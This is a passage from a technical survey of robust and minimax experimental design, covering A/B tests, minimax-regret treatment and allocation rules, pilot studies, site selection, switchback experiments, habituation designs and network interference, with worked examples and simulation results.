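The error divides into variance and bias in the same way when the experimenter chooses only who gets the treatment and analyses the results with a regression. In *Robust Sequential Experimental Design for A/B Testing*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) study experiments in which a firm compares a new policy with its current one. Units, such as days, arrive in sequence, and the experimenter must assign each one to a policy after seeing its covariates but before seeing those of later units.

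The analyst fits a linear model with a treatment term and the covariates. The true outcome also contains an unknown function f of the covariates, which the linear model misses. Let rᵢ be what remains of uᵢ (again +1 for treated units and −1 for the others) after a regression on the covariates, and let R be the sum of the rᵢ². The mean squared error of the estimated treatment effect is

4σ²/R + 4(Σ rᵢfᵢ)²/R²

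The first term is smallest when the covariates are perfectly balanced, which makes R equal the number of units. The second term is the squared bias from any imbalance in f that the regression does not remove.

The four units with covariates 0, 1, 2 and 3 show how the two terms can conflict. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and, as in the hospital pattern, the outcomes for units 0 and 3 are h higher than a straight line predicts.

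| Partition | Variance | Squared bias |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | 1 | h² |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | 1.25 | 0 |
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} | 5 | 0 |

The second partition is slightly unbalanced in the covariate but exactly balanced in the bend, so an experimenter who thinks h could exceed 0.5 should choose it. The first is better for an experimenter who trusts the linear model.

Since f is unknown, Wen and colleagues approximate it with a weighted sum of standard curves, such as polynomials, and limit the size of the weights. They remove the part that a linear model could fit, as Huber did, and take the worst case over the rest. The resulting bound depends on only two sets of running totals: the differences between treated and untreated units in the summed covariates and in the summed values of the curves.

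The algorithm then works backwards from the end of the experiment:

1. For the last unit, the bound itself gives the value of every possible set of final totals.
2. For each earlier stage, the computer simulates thousands of partly finished experiments, using covariates from past data. It works out how good the final bound will be on average if every later choice is the best one.
3. A neural network learns to predict this value from the running totals.
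4. In the real experiment, the computer calculates what the totals would become under each of the two assignments, and chooses the one with the better predicted value.

Unlike simpler sequential methods, which only reduce the current imbalance, this one can accept some imbalance now if later units are likely to correct it. It never randomizes, except perhaps to break ties. Randomizing could not improve the bound, because the bound takes the worst f for each assignment separately, as in Kasy's setup. The protection covers only functions that the chosen curves can approximate.

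Wen and colleagues simulated experiments of 21, 28, 35 and 42 days, with two covariates and an outcome that contained sine and cosine terms. Across 400 repetitions, their design had the lowest mean squared error at every length. The alternatives included coin flips, alternating days, and a 2020 method by Bhat and colleagues that plans ahead in the same way but assumes the linear model is correct. The advantage was largest in the shorter experiments.

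They also tested how much the precaution reduces efficiency when the linear model is correct. Efficiency in the table is relative to the method of Bhat and colleagues, which is optimal in that case.

| Design | Median efficiency, 21 days | Mean squared error, 21 days | Median efficiency, 42 days | Mean squared error, 42 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhat and colleagues | 100% | 0.196 | 100% | 0.093 |
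| Robust sequential design | 99.1% | 0.214 | 98.9% | 0.103 |
| Alternating days | 96.9% | 0.202 | 97.0% | 0.111 |
| Coin flips | 91.4% | 0.228 | 94.9% | 0.105 |

Judged by the medians, the robust design does about 1 percent worse than the optimal method. Its mean squared errors are 9 to 10 percent higher, and at 21 days simply alternating the policies did better than the robust design. Some of this is probably chance, since an average of 400 squared errors is uncertain by about 7 percent. The loss from using the robust design looks small, but we can't tell from these simulations whether it is 1 percent or 10 percent.

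A further test used 40 days of data from a ride-sharing company, with order requests and drivers' online time as covariates and drivers' income as the outcome. The robust design again had the lowest error. However, the researchers added the nonlinear terms themselves, so the test shows that the design works when such curvature exists but gives little evidence of how common it is. The method also assumes that f is the same under both policies. Wen and colleagues outline how to drop this assumption, but the algorithm would then have to keep separate totals for each group, and they leave this extension to future work.

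The design also extends to days divided into 6 or 12 periods, in which a policy can affect the covariates later the same day. One algorithm plans across days and another chooses the policy within each day. In 1,000 simulated experiments per setting, this version also had the lowest error overall. Its objective omits the uncertainty about how each policy changes later covariates, which was too hard to calculate.

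## Minimizing regret in group sizes, sample sizes and sites

When the only goal is estimation, minimizing the largest loss and minimizing the largest regret lead to the same design. The designs can differ when the loss depends on the welfare of people who will get one treatment or another, or when the experimenter compares a design with the best design instead of with a perfect estimate. In these problems, minimizing the largest loss often leads the experimenter to ignore data. Minimizing the largest regret usually avoids this, but it can fail in other ways.

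### Choosing a treatment after the trial

Suppose a health service tests two treatments and then has to choose one for a large population. Each patient's outcome lies between 0 and 1, and the service cares about the average. A maximin rule makes the lowest expected outcome, over all possible states, as high as possible. But in one possible state neither treatment ever works. Every rule then yields 0, the lowest possible value, so every rule is maximin, including those that ignore the trial. Savage's ladder has the same flaw. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, trace this objection to maximin to earlier papers by Charles Manski (2004) and Jörg Stoye (2009).

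Using regret avoids the problem because the service has no regret if neither treatment works. To cause regret, the adversary has to make one treatment better than the other. A large difference makes a wrong choice more harmful, but the trial will probably detect it, and a wrong choice does little harm when the difference is so small that it is hard to detect.

If the service picks the treatment with the better average in a trial with equal groups, its regret is largest when the true difference between treatments is about 0.75 standard errors of the estimate. It then picks the wrong treatment 23 percent of the time, so the expected loss is about 0.17 standard errors. With 300 patients on each treatment, the standard error is at most 4.1 percentage points, and the largest regret is about 0.7 points. This agrees with the exact minimax value of 0.00694 from Stoye's formula, which Guggenberger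 and Huang (2024) use to check a computer method in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*.

Exact formulas are known for only a few cases, such as equal groups. Guggenberger and Huang approximate the others by having the service and the adversary take turns, each choosing the best reply to the average of the other's past moves. With 300 patients per treatment, about 10^13,637 nonrandom rules remain after they use symmetry to narrow the search. Their program took 51 minutes to find a mixture of rules that matched the known value to within a millionth.

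Minimax regret can also make data worthless. Suppose each outcome is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise, and the service cares about the median outcome instead of the average. The median is 1 if more than half of the patients recover and 0 if fewer do. Let treatment A cure 50.1 percent and treatment B 49 percent. With 100 patients on each, a service that picks the treatment with the higher success rate in the trial will choose B more than 40 percent of the time. Averaged over possible trial results, its success rate is about 49.6 percent, so its median outcome is 0. Always choosing A would give a median of 1. Guggenberger and colleagues prove that an adversary can choose success rates that cause this loss for any rule, so every rule has a maximum regret of 1, the largest possible. If the existing treatment's median is known and above 1/2, the only minimax-regret rule is never to adopt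 the new treatment, regardless of the trial results.

### How many units each group should get

The same contrast appears in the choice of group sizes. Suppose the N units are a random sample from a large population, the experimenter treats a share π of them, and treated and untreated outcomes have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀. Then N times the variance of the difference in means is

V = σ₁²/π + σ₀²/(1 − π)

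Treating more units lowers the first term and raises the second. V is smallest when the two changes cancel, which requires σ₁²/π² = σ₀²/(1 − π)². The solution is the Neyman allocation:

π = σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₀), with V = (σ₁ + σ₀)²

Equal groups give V = 2σ₁² + 2σ₀², so their regret is (σ₁ − σ₀)². If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, neither standard deviation can exceed 1/2.

| σ₁ | σ₀ | V with equal groups | V with Neyman allocation | Regret of equal groups | Ratio of variances |
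|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 1.04 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 1.11 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 |

The last row would apply if half of the treated patients recovered and no untreated patient did. An experimenter who knew this would treat nearly everyone. V can get as close to 1/4 as the experimenter likes but can't reach it, because treating everyone leaves no control group.

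Without data, equal groups are best under both criteria, but for different reasons. V is always largest when both standard deviations are 1/2, where it equals 1/(4π(1 − π)). This is smallest at π = 1/2. Regret is largest when one group has all the variation. If the experimenter treats 60 percent of the units, the regret is 0.17 if only treated outcomes vary and 0.375 if only untreated outcomes do. With equal groups, both figures are 1/4, and any other split makes one of them larger than that.

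### Learning from a pilot

The criteria lead to different designs when the experimenter can run a pilot, a small trial before the main one. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, proves that equal groups in the main trial minimize the largest expected V, however strongly the pilot suggests that one group's outcomes vary more. The worst state is still the one in which both standard deviations are 1/2. Any difference in variability that appears in the pilot is then noise, and making the groups unequal in response only increases the variance.

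Equal groups cause no regret in that state. They cause the most regret when the standard deviations are far apart, which a pilot is likely to detect. Yamin shows that with only two pilot observations per group, the smallest achievable worst-case regret is below 1/4. So a minimax-regret experimenter must sometimes use unequal groups.

The plug-in rule, which puts a pilot's estimated standard deviations into Neyman's formula, can fail badly when the pilot is small. Suppose the pilot has 15 people per group and the success rate is 10 percent in both. There is about a one-in-three chance that exactly one group shows no variation. The rule then assigns that group no units in the main trial, so the experimenter can't estimate the effect.

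No one knows how to calculate the exact minimax-regret rule for this problem, so Yamin proposes a simpler one:

1. Use the pilot to calculate a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation.
2. For each possible share treated, find the largest regret over all pairs of standard deviations in the intervals.
3. Choose the share for which this largest regret is smallest.

The minimax-regret rule applies Neyman's formula to the midpoints of the intervals. If σ₁ is between 0.20 and 0.40 and σ₀ is between 0.10 and 0.30, the midpoints are 0.30 and 0.20, so the rule assigns 60 percent of units to treatment. Its regret is at most 0.042 if the intervals are right, compared with a maximum of 0.09 for equal groups.

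The intervals are wide because they allow for any distribution of outcomes between 0 and 1. At the 95 percent level, they extend √(8.76/(m − 1)) on either side of the estimate, where m is the number of pilot units in the group, but never below 0 or above 1/2. With 15 people per group, this margin is 0.79, so the intervals cover the whole range from 0 to 1/2 and the rule keeps the groups equal. The rule can depart from equal groups only if the pilot includes at least 72 people in total. For yes-or-no outcomes, exact intervals reduce this minimum to four people.

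The rule is more cautious than the plug-in rule only because it cuts the intervals off at 0 and 1/2. If neither interval reaches a limit, which requires at least 142 pilot units per group, the midpoints equal the estimates and the two rules are the same.

Yamin tested both rules on simulated data based on published field experiments. The table shows the percentage increase in average variance over the ideal allocation.

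| Experiment | No pilot | Regret rule, pilot of 100 | Regret rule, pilot of 500 | Plug-in rule, pilot of 100 | Plug-in rule, pilot of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers' replies to résumés, two groups | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.44 | infinite | 0.48 |
| Incentives to collect HIV results, four treatments and a control | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0.34 | infinite | 0.41 |
| Reference letters for job seekers, two groups for each sex | 5.59 | 5.59 | 2.94 | 26.01 | 3.86 |

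"Infinite" means that the plug-in rule left a group empty in at least one of the 500 simulated pilots. In the first row, even knowing the standard deviations exactly would save less than 1 percent of the sample. The résumé study has the largest potential gain of the seven two-group comparisons that Yamin simulated, so equal groups are hard to improve on in simple trials like these. Adjusting the allocation is worth more in the other two experiments because they have more group sizes to choose.

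Few researchers use pilots in this way. Of 10,905 trials in an economics registry between 2016 and 2025, 991 reported a pilot, but only 24 reported using it to set the chances of treatment. The median pilot had about 300 observations, and about a tenth had fewer than 30.

### How large the pilot should be

If the pilot's observations don't count toward the final estimate, they have to pay for themselves through better group sizes. The pilot can then be worthwhile only if its share of the total sample is at most

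(σ₁ − σ₀)²/(2(σ₁² + σ₀²))

When one standard deviation is twice the other, this is 10 percent, or 100 units in an experiment with 1,000. The rule cannot react to fewer than 72 observations, so the range is narrow, from 72 to 100.

A pilot adds less regret if the experimenter combines its results with those of the main trial. Its m units then add regret only because they are split into equal groups, and each adds at most 1/4. The rule's worst-case regret for each of the other n − m units falls roughly in proportion to 1/√m. The total is therefore smallest when m and n/√m are similar, so m should grow like n^(2/3). Yamin suggests a pilot of about that size, which is 100 units out of 1,000 or 466 out of 10,000.

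No plan's worst-case regret falls faster than this one's as n grows, but the constants in the proof are too loose to show whether a pilot helps in an experiment of a given size. In the résumé simulations, a pilot of 100 ruled out at least one of the extreme cases only 3.2 percent of the time. No pilot plan can do better than having no pilot in every state. If the two standard deviations are equal, any plan that ever responds to its pilot does worse.

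### Stratum sizes from observational data

An experimenter without a pilot may have records of people who chose for themselves whether to take the treatment. In *Designing experiments informed by observational studies*, Rosenman and Owen (2021) use such records to decide how many people to recruit from each stratum (a subgroup such as an age band) and how many of them to treat. The records affect only the group sizes, so hidden differences between people who chose the treatment and those who didn't can make the experiment less precise but can't bias its estimate.

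The analysis assumes yes-or-no outcomes, whose variance is p(1 − p) for a success rate p. People with the same recorded characteristics may have different odds of taking the treatment for reasons related to their outcomes, which could distort the observed success rates. The experimenter therefore sets a limit, Γ, on the factor by which a person's true odds of taking the treatment may differ from the odds predicted by their recorded characteristics. A value of 1 means no hidden bias. For each Γ, a computer finds the highest and lowest success rates consistent with the data, and resampling the data adds an allowance for chance. This gives a set of possible variances for each stratum.

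Rosenman and Owen measure regret against a default design, such as equally sized groups in every stratum, whereas Yamin measures it against the ideal allocation. Keeping the default therefore has zero regret, so Rosenman and Owen's method departs from it only if the new allocation is better for every combination of variances in the set.

Rosenman and Owen's standard is stricter than Yamin's. In the example with σ₁ between 0.20 and 0.40 and σ₀ between 0.10 and 0.30, 60 percent of the sample is treated under Yamin's rule. But the true values could be 0.20 and 0.30, in which case treating more than half is worse than equal groups, so under the stricter standard the experimenter should keep the groups equal. That standard suits someone who would have to explain why an unusual design did worse than the usual one.

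They tried the method on the Women's Health Initiative, an American study of hormone therapy that included a randomized trial of 16,608 women and an observational study of 53,054 comparable women. The outcome was coronary heart disease. They used the observational data to plan experiments with 1,000 women, simulated those experiments by resampling part of the trial data, and compared the resulting estimates with estimates from the rest of the trial data.

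With strata based on age and history of cardiovascular disease, the method reduced the squared error by 5 to 6 percent compared with equal groups when Γ was 1 or 1.1. The researchers also tried strata based only on the amount of sunlight where each woman enrolled, which should be irrelevant, and the method chose equal groups once they allowed for any hidden bias. With all three variables there were 30 strata, and for Γ = 1.5 its squared error was 1.6 percent lower than with equal groups and 3.6 percent lower than with the plug-in allocation. The plug-in allocation did better when age was the only variable, because caution wasn't needed there.

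These gains are modest, and they depend on women in the same stratum having the same average outcomes in the trial as in the observational study. Strict entry rules for a trial could easily make that false.

### How many people to test

Most researchers choose a sample size that gives a good chance of detecting an effect of a certain size. In 2016 Manski and Aleksey Tetenov proposed near-optimality as an alternative. By this standard, a trial is large enough if, in every possible state, the treatment chosen afterwards performs on average within a small margin of the best one.

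For yes-or-no outcomes and equal groups, the largest regret is about 0.17/√n, where n is the total number of patients. Limiting regret to one percentage point therefore requires about 290 patients. A conventional trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point difference at the 5 percent level could need about 78,000. Near-optimality requires far fewer patients because picking the wrong treatment does little harm when the two are almost equally good.

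This calculation ignores the participants' own welfare, which is reasonable when the trial is tiny compared with the population that will use its results. But an online shop with 1,000 customers, or a hospital with 1,000 patients who have a rare disease, may have to test on a large part of the population it wants to help. In a test-and-roll experiment, m of N people take part in a trial with equal groups, and the other N − m get whichever treatment did better. If τ is the treatment effect and e the probability of picking the worse treatment, the total regret is

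m|τ|/2 + (N − m)|τ|e

The first term is the loss to the half of the participants who get the worse treatment. A larger trial increases this loss but reduces e.

Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, show that minimax regret gives no guidance here unless both the effect and the noise have limits. If the effect can be arbitrarily large, the first term makes the worst-case regret infinite for every m. Limiting the effect to τ̄ is not enough, because unlimited noise can make the trial no better than a coin flip at identifying the better treatment. On average, half of the population then gets the worse treatment, and the worst-case regret is Nτ̄/2 whatever the trial's size.

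With both limits in place, minimax regret gives a sample size, but that size depends heavily on the limits. The table shows Kawato and Sakaguchi's results for known standard deviations of 2 and 4.

| Largest possible effect | N = 500 | N = 1,000 | N = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 180 | 534 |
| 3 | 56 | 86 | 244 |
| 10 | 24 | 36 | 106 |

Allowing for larger effects makes the recommended trial smaller, because leaving participants on the worse treatment could do more harm. Yes-or-no outcomes automatically limit both the effect and the noise. For 1,000 people, the same formula gives a trial of about 50, but the worst case includes a treatment that turns every failure into a success. If the experimenter rules out effects above 20 percentage points, the recommended trial size rises to about 160.

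Kawato and Sakaguchi therefore ask only which sample sizes the experimenter can rule out without any such limits. If the effect is tiny compared with the noise, the chance of choosing correctly exceeds one half by an amount proportional to √m. The benefit of the trial is then proportional to (N − m)√m, which is largest when m is N/3. Stronger effects are easier to detect, so they call for smaller trials. A trial of N/3 therefore has less regret than any larger one, whatever the effect and the noise. Every smaller size is best for some combination of effect and noise, so none can be ruled out.

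This rule of thumb sets a useful ceiling, but an experimenter with 1,000 people could still choose any number up to about 333. A rough idea of how large the effect is relative to the noise narrows the range from both ends. With three or more treatments, there is no ceiling if the variances differ even slightly.

### Where to run the experiment

A government that can afford to test a policy in only a few places may want to use the results in many others. The effect can differ between places, so the government should choose test sites that are informative about the rest. Minimizing the largest loss again doesn't help the government choose, because if the policy might do harm everywhere, the safest decision is never to adopt it, wherever the tests take place.

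*Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the government knows an upper bound C on how much the policy's effect differs between any two sites. If a test in one site shows an effect of exactly zero, the effect in another site could be anywhere between −C and C. Adopting the policy there could lead to regret of up to C, and so could rejecting it. Giving the policy to a random half of the site's population limits the regret to C/2.

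They prove that if every C is more than about 1.25 times the largest standard error of the relevant estimates, the worst-case regret is half the average of C between each site and its nearest test site. C must also behave like a distance, so two sites that are both close to a third can't be far from each other. Minimizing regret then means choosing the k test sites that minimize the total distance from all sites to their nearest test site. This is the k-median problem, which planners also solve to decide where to put warehouses.

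For example, suppose five towns have the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 on some characteristic, and distance is the difference in value. The best single test site is the middle town, at 2, with a total distance of 12. With two test sites, the government can reduce the total to its minimum of 4 by testing in the town at 10 and in the town at either 1 or 2. The second test goes to the unusual town because results from the other towns are a poor guide to what would happen there.

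In this solution, each site's decision relies only on the nearest test, even when several are available. Averaging several estimates would reduce the noise but bring in evidence from less similar places, which in the worst case does more harm than the noise. If the sites hardly differ, the government should instead combine all the results and choose the sites with the most precise estimates.

Montiel Olea and colleagues apply the method to a trial in Bangladesh that taught rural families to receive money by mobile phone from relatives working in Dhaka. The trial covered one migration route, between Dhaka and the poor district of Gaibandha. They compare 41 such routes on 13 characteristics, including distance, income and household size. The k-median choice for a single test is the route between Dhaka and Pabna, whose characteristics are mostly closer to the middle of the range than Gaibandha's.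 For two tests, the method adds the less typical route between Dhaka and Pirojpur, which is a good match for some routes that Pabna matches poorly.

An earlier Bayesian analysis of the same routes chose a different pair, which ranks 455th of the 820 possible pairs by the k-median criterion. Its total distance is 17 percent above the minimum, which means many pairs are not much worse than the best. The k-median problem is hard in general, but standard software solved every case with up to ten test sites in less than a second, while checking all 1.1 billion sets of ten took about five hours.

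A second application uses a survey experiment on attitudes to immigration in 15 European countries. The method picks Denmark, France, Ireland, Slovenia, Sweden and Switzerland as the six test sites. Decisions for the United Kingdom would rely only on the French results. The Swedish and Swiss results would each guide decisions only in their own country, apparently because no other country is similar enough to stand in for either one. Both applications compare the chosen sites, not the resulting decisions, so they don't show whether the method leads to better policies. The choice of sites also depends on how the researcher weights their characteristics when measuring distance, and no weighting is obviously right.

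Many experimenters would prefer to pick the sites at random. As in the dispute between Kasy and Wald, this can reduce the worst-case regret only if the adversary has to choose the effects before the draw. In a simple example with two sites and one test, always testing in the same site has a worst-case regret 60 percent higher than the best random choice. But if the government can run enough tests to include the closest possible test site to every place where it might adopt the policy, the k-median choice is optimal whether the adversary chooses before or after the draw.

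## Experiments where treatment affects other units or later periods

Most of the designs so far assume that a unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment. This fails when a ride-hailing firm tries a new fare rule on half of a city's drivers, because those drivers may affect how the others work. The difference between the two halves is a poor estimate of the effect of switching the whole city. In a switchback experiment, the firm instead treats the city as one unit and switches it back and forth between the two rules. Drivers under different rules no longer work side by side, but one period's treatment can affect the next period's outcomes, since fares in one hour may change which drivers are on the road in the next.

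### Switchback experiments

*Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) derives a minimax schedule for switching between treatment and control. There are T periods, and the carryover length m is the number of earlier periods whose treatments can still affect an outcome. If m is 2, the outcome in period 5 depends on the treatments in periods 3, 4 and 5, but not on earlier ones. Every potential outcome lies between −B and B. The target is the average difference between the outcome after m + 1 consecutive periods of treatment and the outcome after m + 1 consecutive periods of control.

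The experimenter chooses when to flip a coin, and each flip fixes the treatment until the next one. An outcome is usable only if all of its m + 1 relevant periods had the same treatment. The estimator is

estimate = (1/(T − m)) × Σ sₜYₜ, summed over t from m + 1 to T

If all m + 1 periods were treated, the weight sₜ is 1 divided by the probability of that outcome. If all m + 1 were control periods, the weight is minus 1 divided by the probability of that outcome. Otherwise it is zero. These weights make the estimator unbiased.

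Neighbouring outcomes depend on some of the same coin flips. If two usable outcomes share a flip, they come from the same treatment, so their weights have the same sign. The adversary therefore gives all the outcomes the same sign, so that their errors add up instead of cancelling. Bojinov and colleagues prove that in the worst cases, treatment has no effect and the relevant outcomes are either all B or all −B. Centring outcomes at the midpoint of their range also helps here. For a rate between 0 and 1, it halves B and divides the worst-case error by four.

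Fair coins are best against these patterns. If an outcome depends on one coin that gives treatment with probability q, its weight is 1/q under treatment and −1/(1 − q) under control, and the average squared weight is 1/q + 1/(1 − q). This is 4 for a fair coin and 6.25 if q is 0.2. The corresponding sums for outcomes that depend on several coins are also smallest when every coin is fair.

The remaining choice is how often to flip. With fair coins, the worst-case mean squared error is B²/(T − m)² times a sum over all ordered pairs of outcomes, including each outcome paired with itself. A pair that shares j coins adds 2^(j+1) to the sum, and a pair that shares none adds nothing. If the experimenter flips rarely, many outcomes share a coin. If the experimenter flips often, each outcome depends on several coins, so few outcomes are usable and those few get large weights. When T is a multiple of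 m and at least 4m, the best times to flip are

1, 2m + 1, 3m + 1, …, T − 2m + 1

The table compares schedules for 12 periods with m = 2. Ten outcomes count, because the first two periods lack a full history.

| Periods with a coin flip | Usable outcomes on average, out of 10 | Worst-case mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.00B² |
| 1, 7 | 9 | 2.88B² |
| 1, 5, 7, 9 (optimal) | 7 | 2.56B² |
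| 1, 4, 7, 10 | 7 | 2.72B² |
| Every period | 2.5 | 3.68B² |

In the optimal schedule, the first and last runs are twice as long as the others, so that each coin flip affects the same number of outcomes, here four. Twelve periods are too few for a useful guarantee, since estimating zero without running an experiment would give a worst-case error of 4B². In a simulation with 120 periods and every outcome equal to 10, Bojinov and colleagues found a mean squared error of 26.8 with the optimal schedule, 27.9 with a flip every three periods and 33.7 with a flip every period. The optimal schedule also did best in a more ordinary model with noise and a real effect, where flipping every period gave an error 28 to 32 percent larger.

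The schedule depends on how long the carryover lasts. If effects last two hours, the firm should flip a coin about every two hours, whether it records outcomes every hour or every half hour.

The optimum applies only to designs with fixed flipping times and this estimator. Hu (2026) draws the length of each run at random in *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks*, so the chance of a switch can depend on how long the current treatment has lasted. In long experiments, this lowers the worst-case mean squared error by at least 32 percent compared with independent coin flips for fixed-length blocks. With several cities, the experimenter can flip a separate coin for each city at the same times, as in *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025).

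### Misjudging the carryover

The schedule requires a guess at m. Bojinov and colleagues simulated three guesses, with a true carryover length of 2 and a true effect of 3. The last column adds the squared bias to the variance.

| Assumed carryover length | Average estimate | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 4.00 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3.02 | 7.96 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 3.01 | 11.92 | 11.9 |

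A guess that is too long makes the estimator less precise but leaves it unbiased, while one that is too short biases it, here by a third of the effect. The short guess still has the smallest mean squared error in this simulation, because the variance is so large with 120 periods. When the true effect is 9, that advantage nearly disappears: the mean squared error is 18.9 for the short guess and 20.1 for the correct one. A longer experiment reduces the variance but not the bias, and Bojinov and colleagues advise guessing slightly too long rather than much too short.

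They also propose a test of whether carryover lasts longer than some number of periods. The experimenter runs one experiment designed for a short carryover and another designed for a longer one, in two cities or in two well-separated stretches of time. If carryover is no longer than the shorter design assumes, both experiments estimate the same effect, so a large difference between the estimates is evidence against that assumption. The test needs a lot of data. In single simulated runs where carryover lasted 2 periods, the p-value for the hypothesis that it lasts at most 1 was 0.35 with 120 periods, 0.16 with 1,020 and 0.037 with 2,010. If each period is an hour, 2,010 periods take about 12 weeks in each city.

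Randomization tests can also depend on the guess. A test of the hypothesis that no treatment history changes any outcome is valid whatever m is. But a firm may want to test only whether permanent treatment and permanent control give the same results. That weaker hypothesis does not determine what happens after a mixture of treatments. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) therefore reassigns only sections that had one treatment throughout, and its test is valid if the experimenter has specified the carryover length correctly.

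### People who get used to a treatment

An experimenter with many units can study carryover directly by giving the units different treatment histories. *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (Basse, Ding and Toulis, 2019) starts from an American programme that mailed households monthly reports on their energy use. Households cut their consumption after the first report, but the effect shrank greatly after a few more.

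Basse and colleagues divide the effect in period t into two parts. The instantaneous effect is the difference between people treated only in period t and people never treated. The habituation effect is the difference between people treated in every period and people treated only in period t. The two add up to the difference between always and never treating.

In a pulse design, each person gets treatment always, never or in just one period. The loss adds up the squared errors of both estimated effects for every period from the second on. Because the set of possible outcomes is symmetric across people, the relabelling argument for complete randomization applies again, and chance should decide who gets which history. The groups should not be equal in size, however. The worst-case loss is proportional to

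(T − 1)/N₁ + (T − 1)/N₀ + 2 × Σ 1/Nₜ, summed over t from 2 to T

where N₁ people always get treatment, N₀ never do, and Nₜ get it only in period t. The always and never groups each serve in T − 1 comparisons, while each single-period group serves in two. The best sizes are proportional to the square roots of these counts. With 10,000 people and 30 periods, about 1,040 people should always get treatment, 1,040 should never get it, and 273 should get it in each of the 29 single periods. Equal groups would have about 322 people each and a worst-case loss about a third larger.

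The experimenter can do better by also using people as controls before they are treated. Someone whose only treatment comes in period 20, for example, is untreated until then. With these extra controls, the never-treated group can be much smaller, and the groups treated later should be larger. The same results hold for wedge designs, in which people who start treatment keep it, because a person's treatment history is the same in both designs through the first treated period.

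*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) extends the wedge design to people who make decisions with an algorithm's advice, such as doctors making diagnoses. Over time, a doctor may learn to use the advice well, start accepting it uncritically, or start ignoring it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of such advice and found that only 51 dealt with these changes.

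Their stepped double wedge design has one group that always sees the advice, one that never does, groups that start seeing it in each later period, and groups that stop seeing it in each later period. The last kind, which is new, lets the experimenter estimate a skilling effect, which compares doctors who have just lost the advice with doctors who never had it. A negative value means relying on the advice has made doctors worse at deciding alone. The design also estimates the effects of constant advice and of first-time advice, and the difference between them, which is the habituation effect.

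The loss again adds up the squared errors. For 200 doctors and five periods, Wang and Baiocchi's formulas give these group sizes after rounding:

| History | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice starts in | 19 | 20 | 21 | 24 |
| Advice stops in | 14 | 14 | 15 | 18 |

Another 25 doctors always see the advice and 30 never do. Groups that change later are larger because they serve as always-advised or never-advised doctors until they change. Groups that start seeing the advice are larger than groups that stop because each appears in two comparisons instead of one. The unequal sizes reduce the worst-case loss by only about 5 percent compared with ten groups of 20.

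The variety of histories has a larger drawback. In the last period, only 55 of the 200 doctors have received the advice in every period or in none, so only they can contribute to the estimated effect of constant advice. A trial that gave each doctor the advice either always or never would use all 200 for this estimate, but it could not estimate the other three effects.

Many trials instead randomize whether a doctor gets advice on each case. The comparison then mostly measures the effect of advice on doctors who have had it on about half of their earlier cases. Wang and Baiocchi prove that this estimate is biased if outcomes steadily improve or steadily worsen with the number of cases on which a doctor has had advice.

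### Networks and outcomes that go unobserved together

One person's treatment can also affect other people's outcomes. An exposure mapping reduces everyone's treatments to each person's exposure, the part that matters to that person, such as whether they get a discount and how many of their friends do. The mapping is correct if a person's outcome is the same under any two assignments that give them the same exposure. Each person then has one potential outcome for each possible exposure, and the experiment reveals one of them.

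*Minimax designs and estimators for causal inference under network interference*, by Vishesh Karwa and Edoardo Airoldi (November 2026), uses this description to find limits that no estimator can beat. Suppose there are ten villages of five people, outcomes lie between −1 and 1, and each person's outcome can depend on the treatment of everyone in the village. The experimenter wants to estimate the total effect, which is the difference between treating everybody and treating nobody. If a separate fair coin flip decides each person's treatment, each village has a 1 in 32 chance of being fully treated, and there is a 73 percent chance that no village is fully treated.

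In one possible world, everyone in a fully treated village has an outcome of 1, and in another they have an outcome of −1. All other outcomes are 0 in both worlds. The total effect is 1 in the first world and −1 in the second, but the two worlds produce the same data whenever no village is fully treated. In that case, any estimate has an average squared error of at least 1 across the two worlds. The worst-case mean squared error of this design is therefore at least 0.73 for any estimator.

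In general, if two worlds have effects that differ by Δ, and all the outcomes on which they differ go unobserved with probability ρ, then

worst-case mean squared error ≥ ρΔ²/4

For unbiased estimators, ρ/(1 − ρ) replaces ρ, which raises the bound in the example to 2.7. An unbiased estimator has to give very large weights to the rare informative draws to make up for the draws that provide no information.

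Assigning whole villages to treatment or control by coin flip avoids the problem, because the chance that no village is fully treated falls to 1 in 1,024. The adversary can still vary each village's outcomes separately, and adding up the resulting errors gives a lower bound of 1/10 on the risk. Karwa and Airoldi show that if the experimenter knows who lives where, the minimax risk with ξ villages is between 1/ξ and 4/ξ, so the effective sample size is the number of villages, however many people live in them.

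Friendships rarely divide people into separate villages. The direct effect compares treating one person with treating nobody, so we observe the relevant treated outcome only for treated people whose friends are all untreated. Two friends can't both meet this condition, so the minimax risk is at least a constant divided by the size of the largest group in which no two people are friends. If each of n people has d friends, the risk is at most a constant times (d + 1)/n. For the total effect, assigning the same treatment to everyone in a cluster of connected people achieves a rate of (d + 1)/n, where d is now the average number of friends, provided that the number of people within a few steps of anyone doesn't grow too fast.

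On some networks, requiring an estimator to be unbiased can multiply the minimax risk by a factor of order √n. This can happen when a small, densely connected core is hard to observe. An estimator that ignores the core avoids this increase but is slightly biased.

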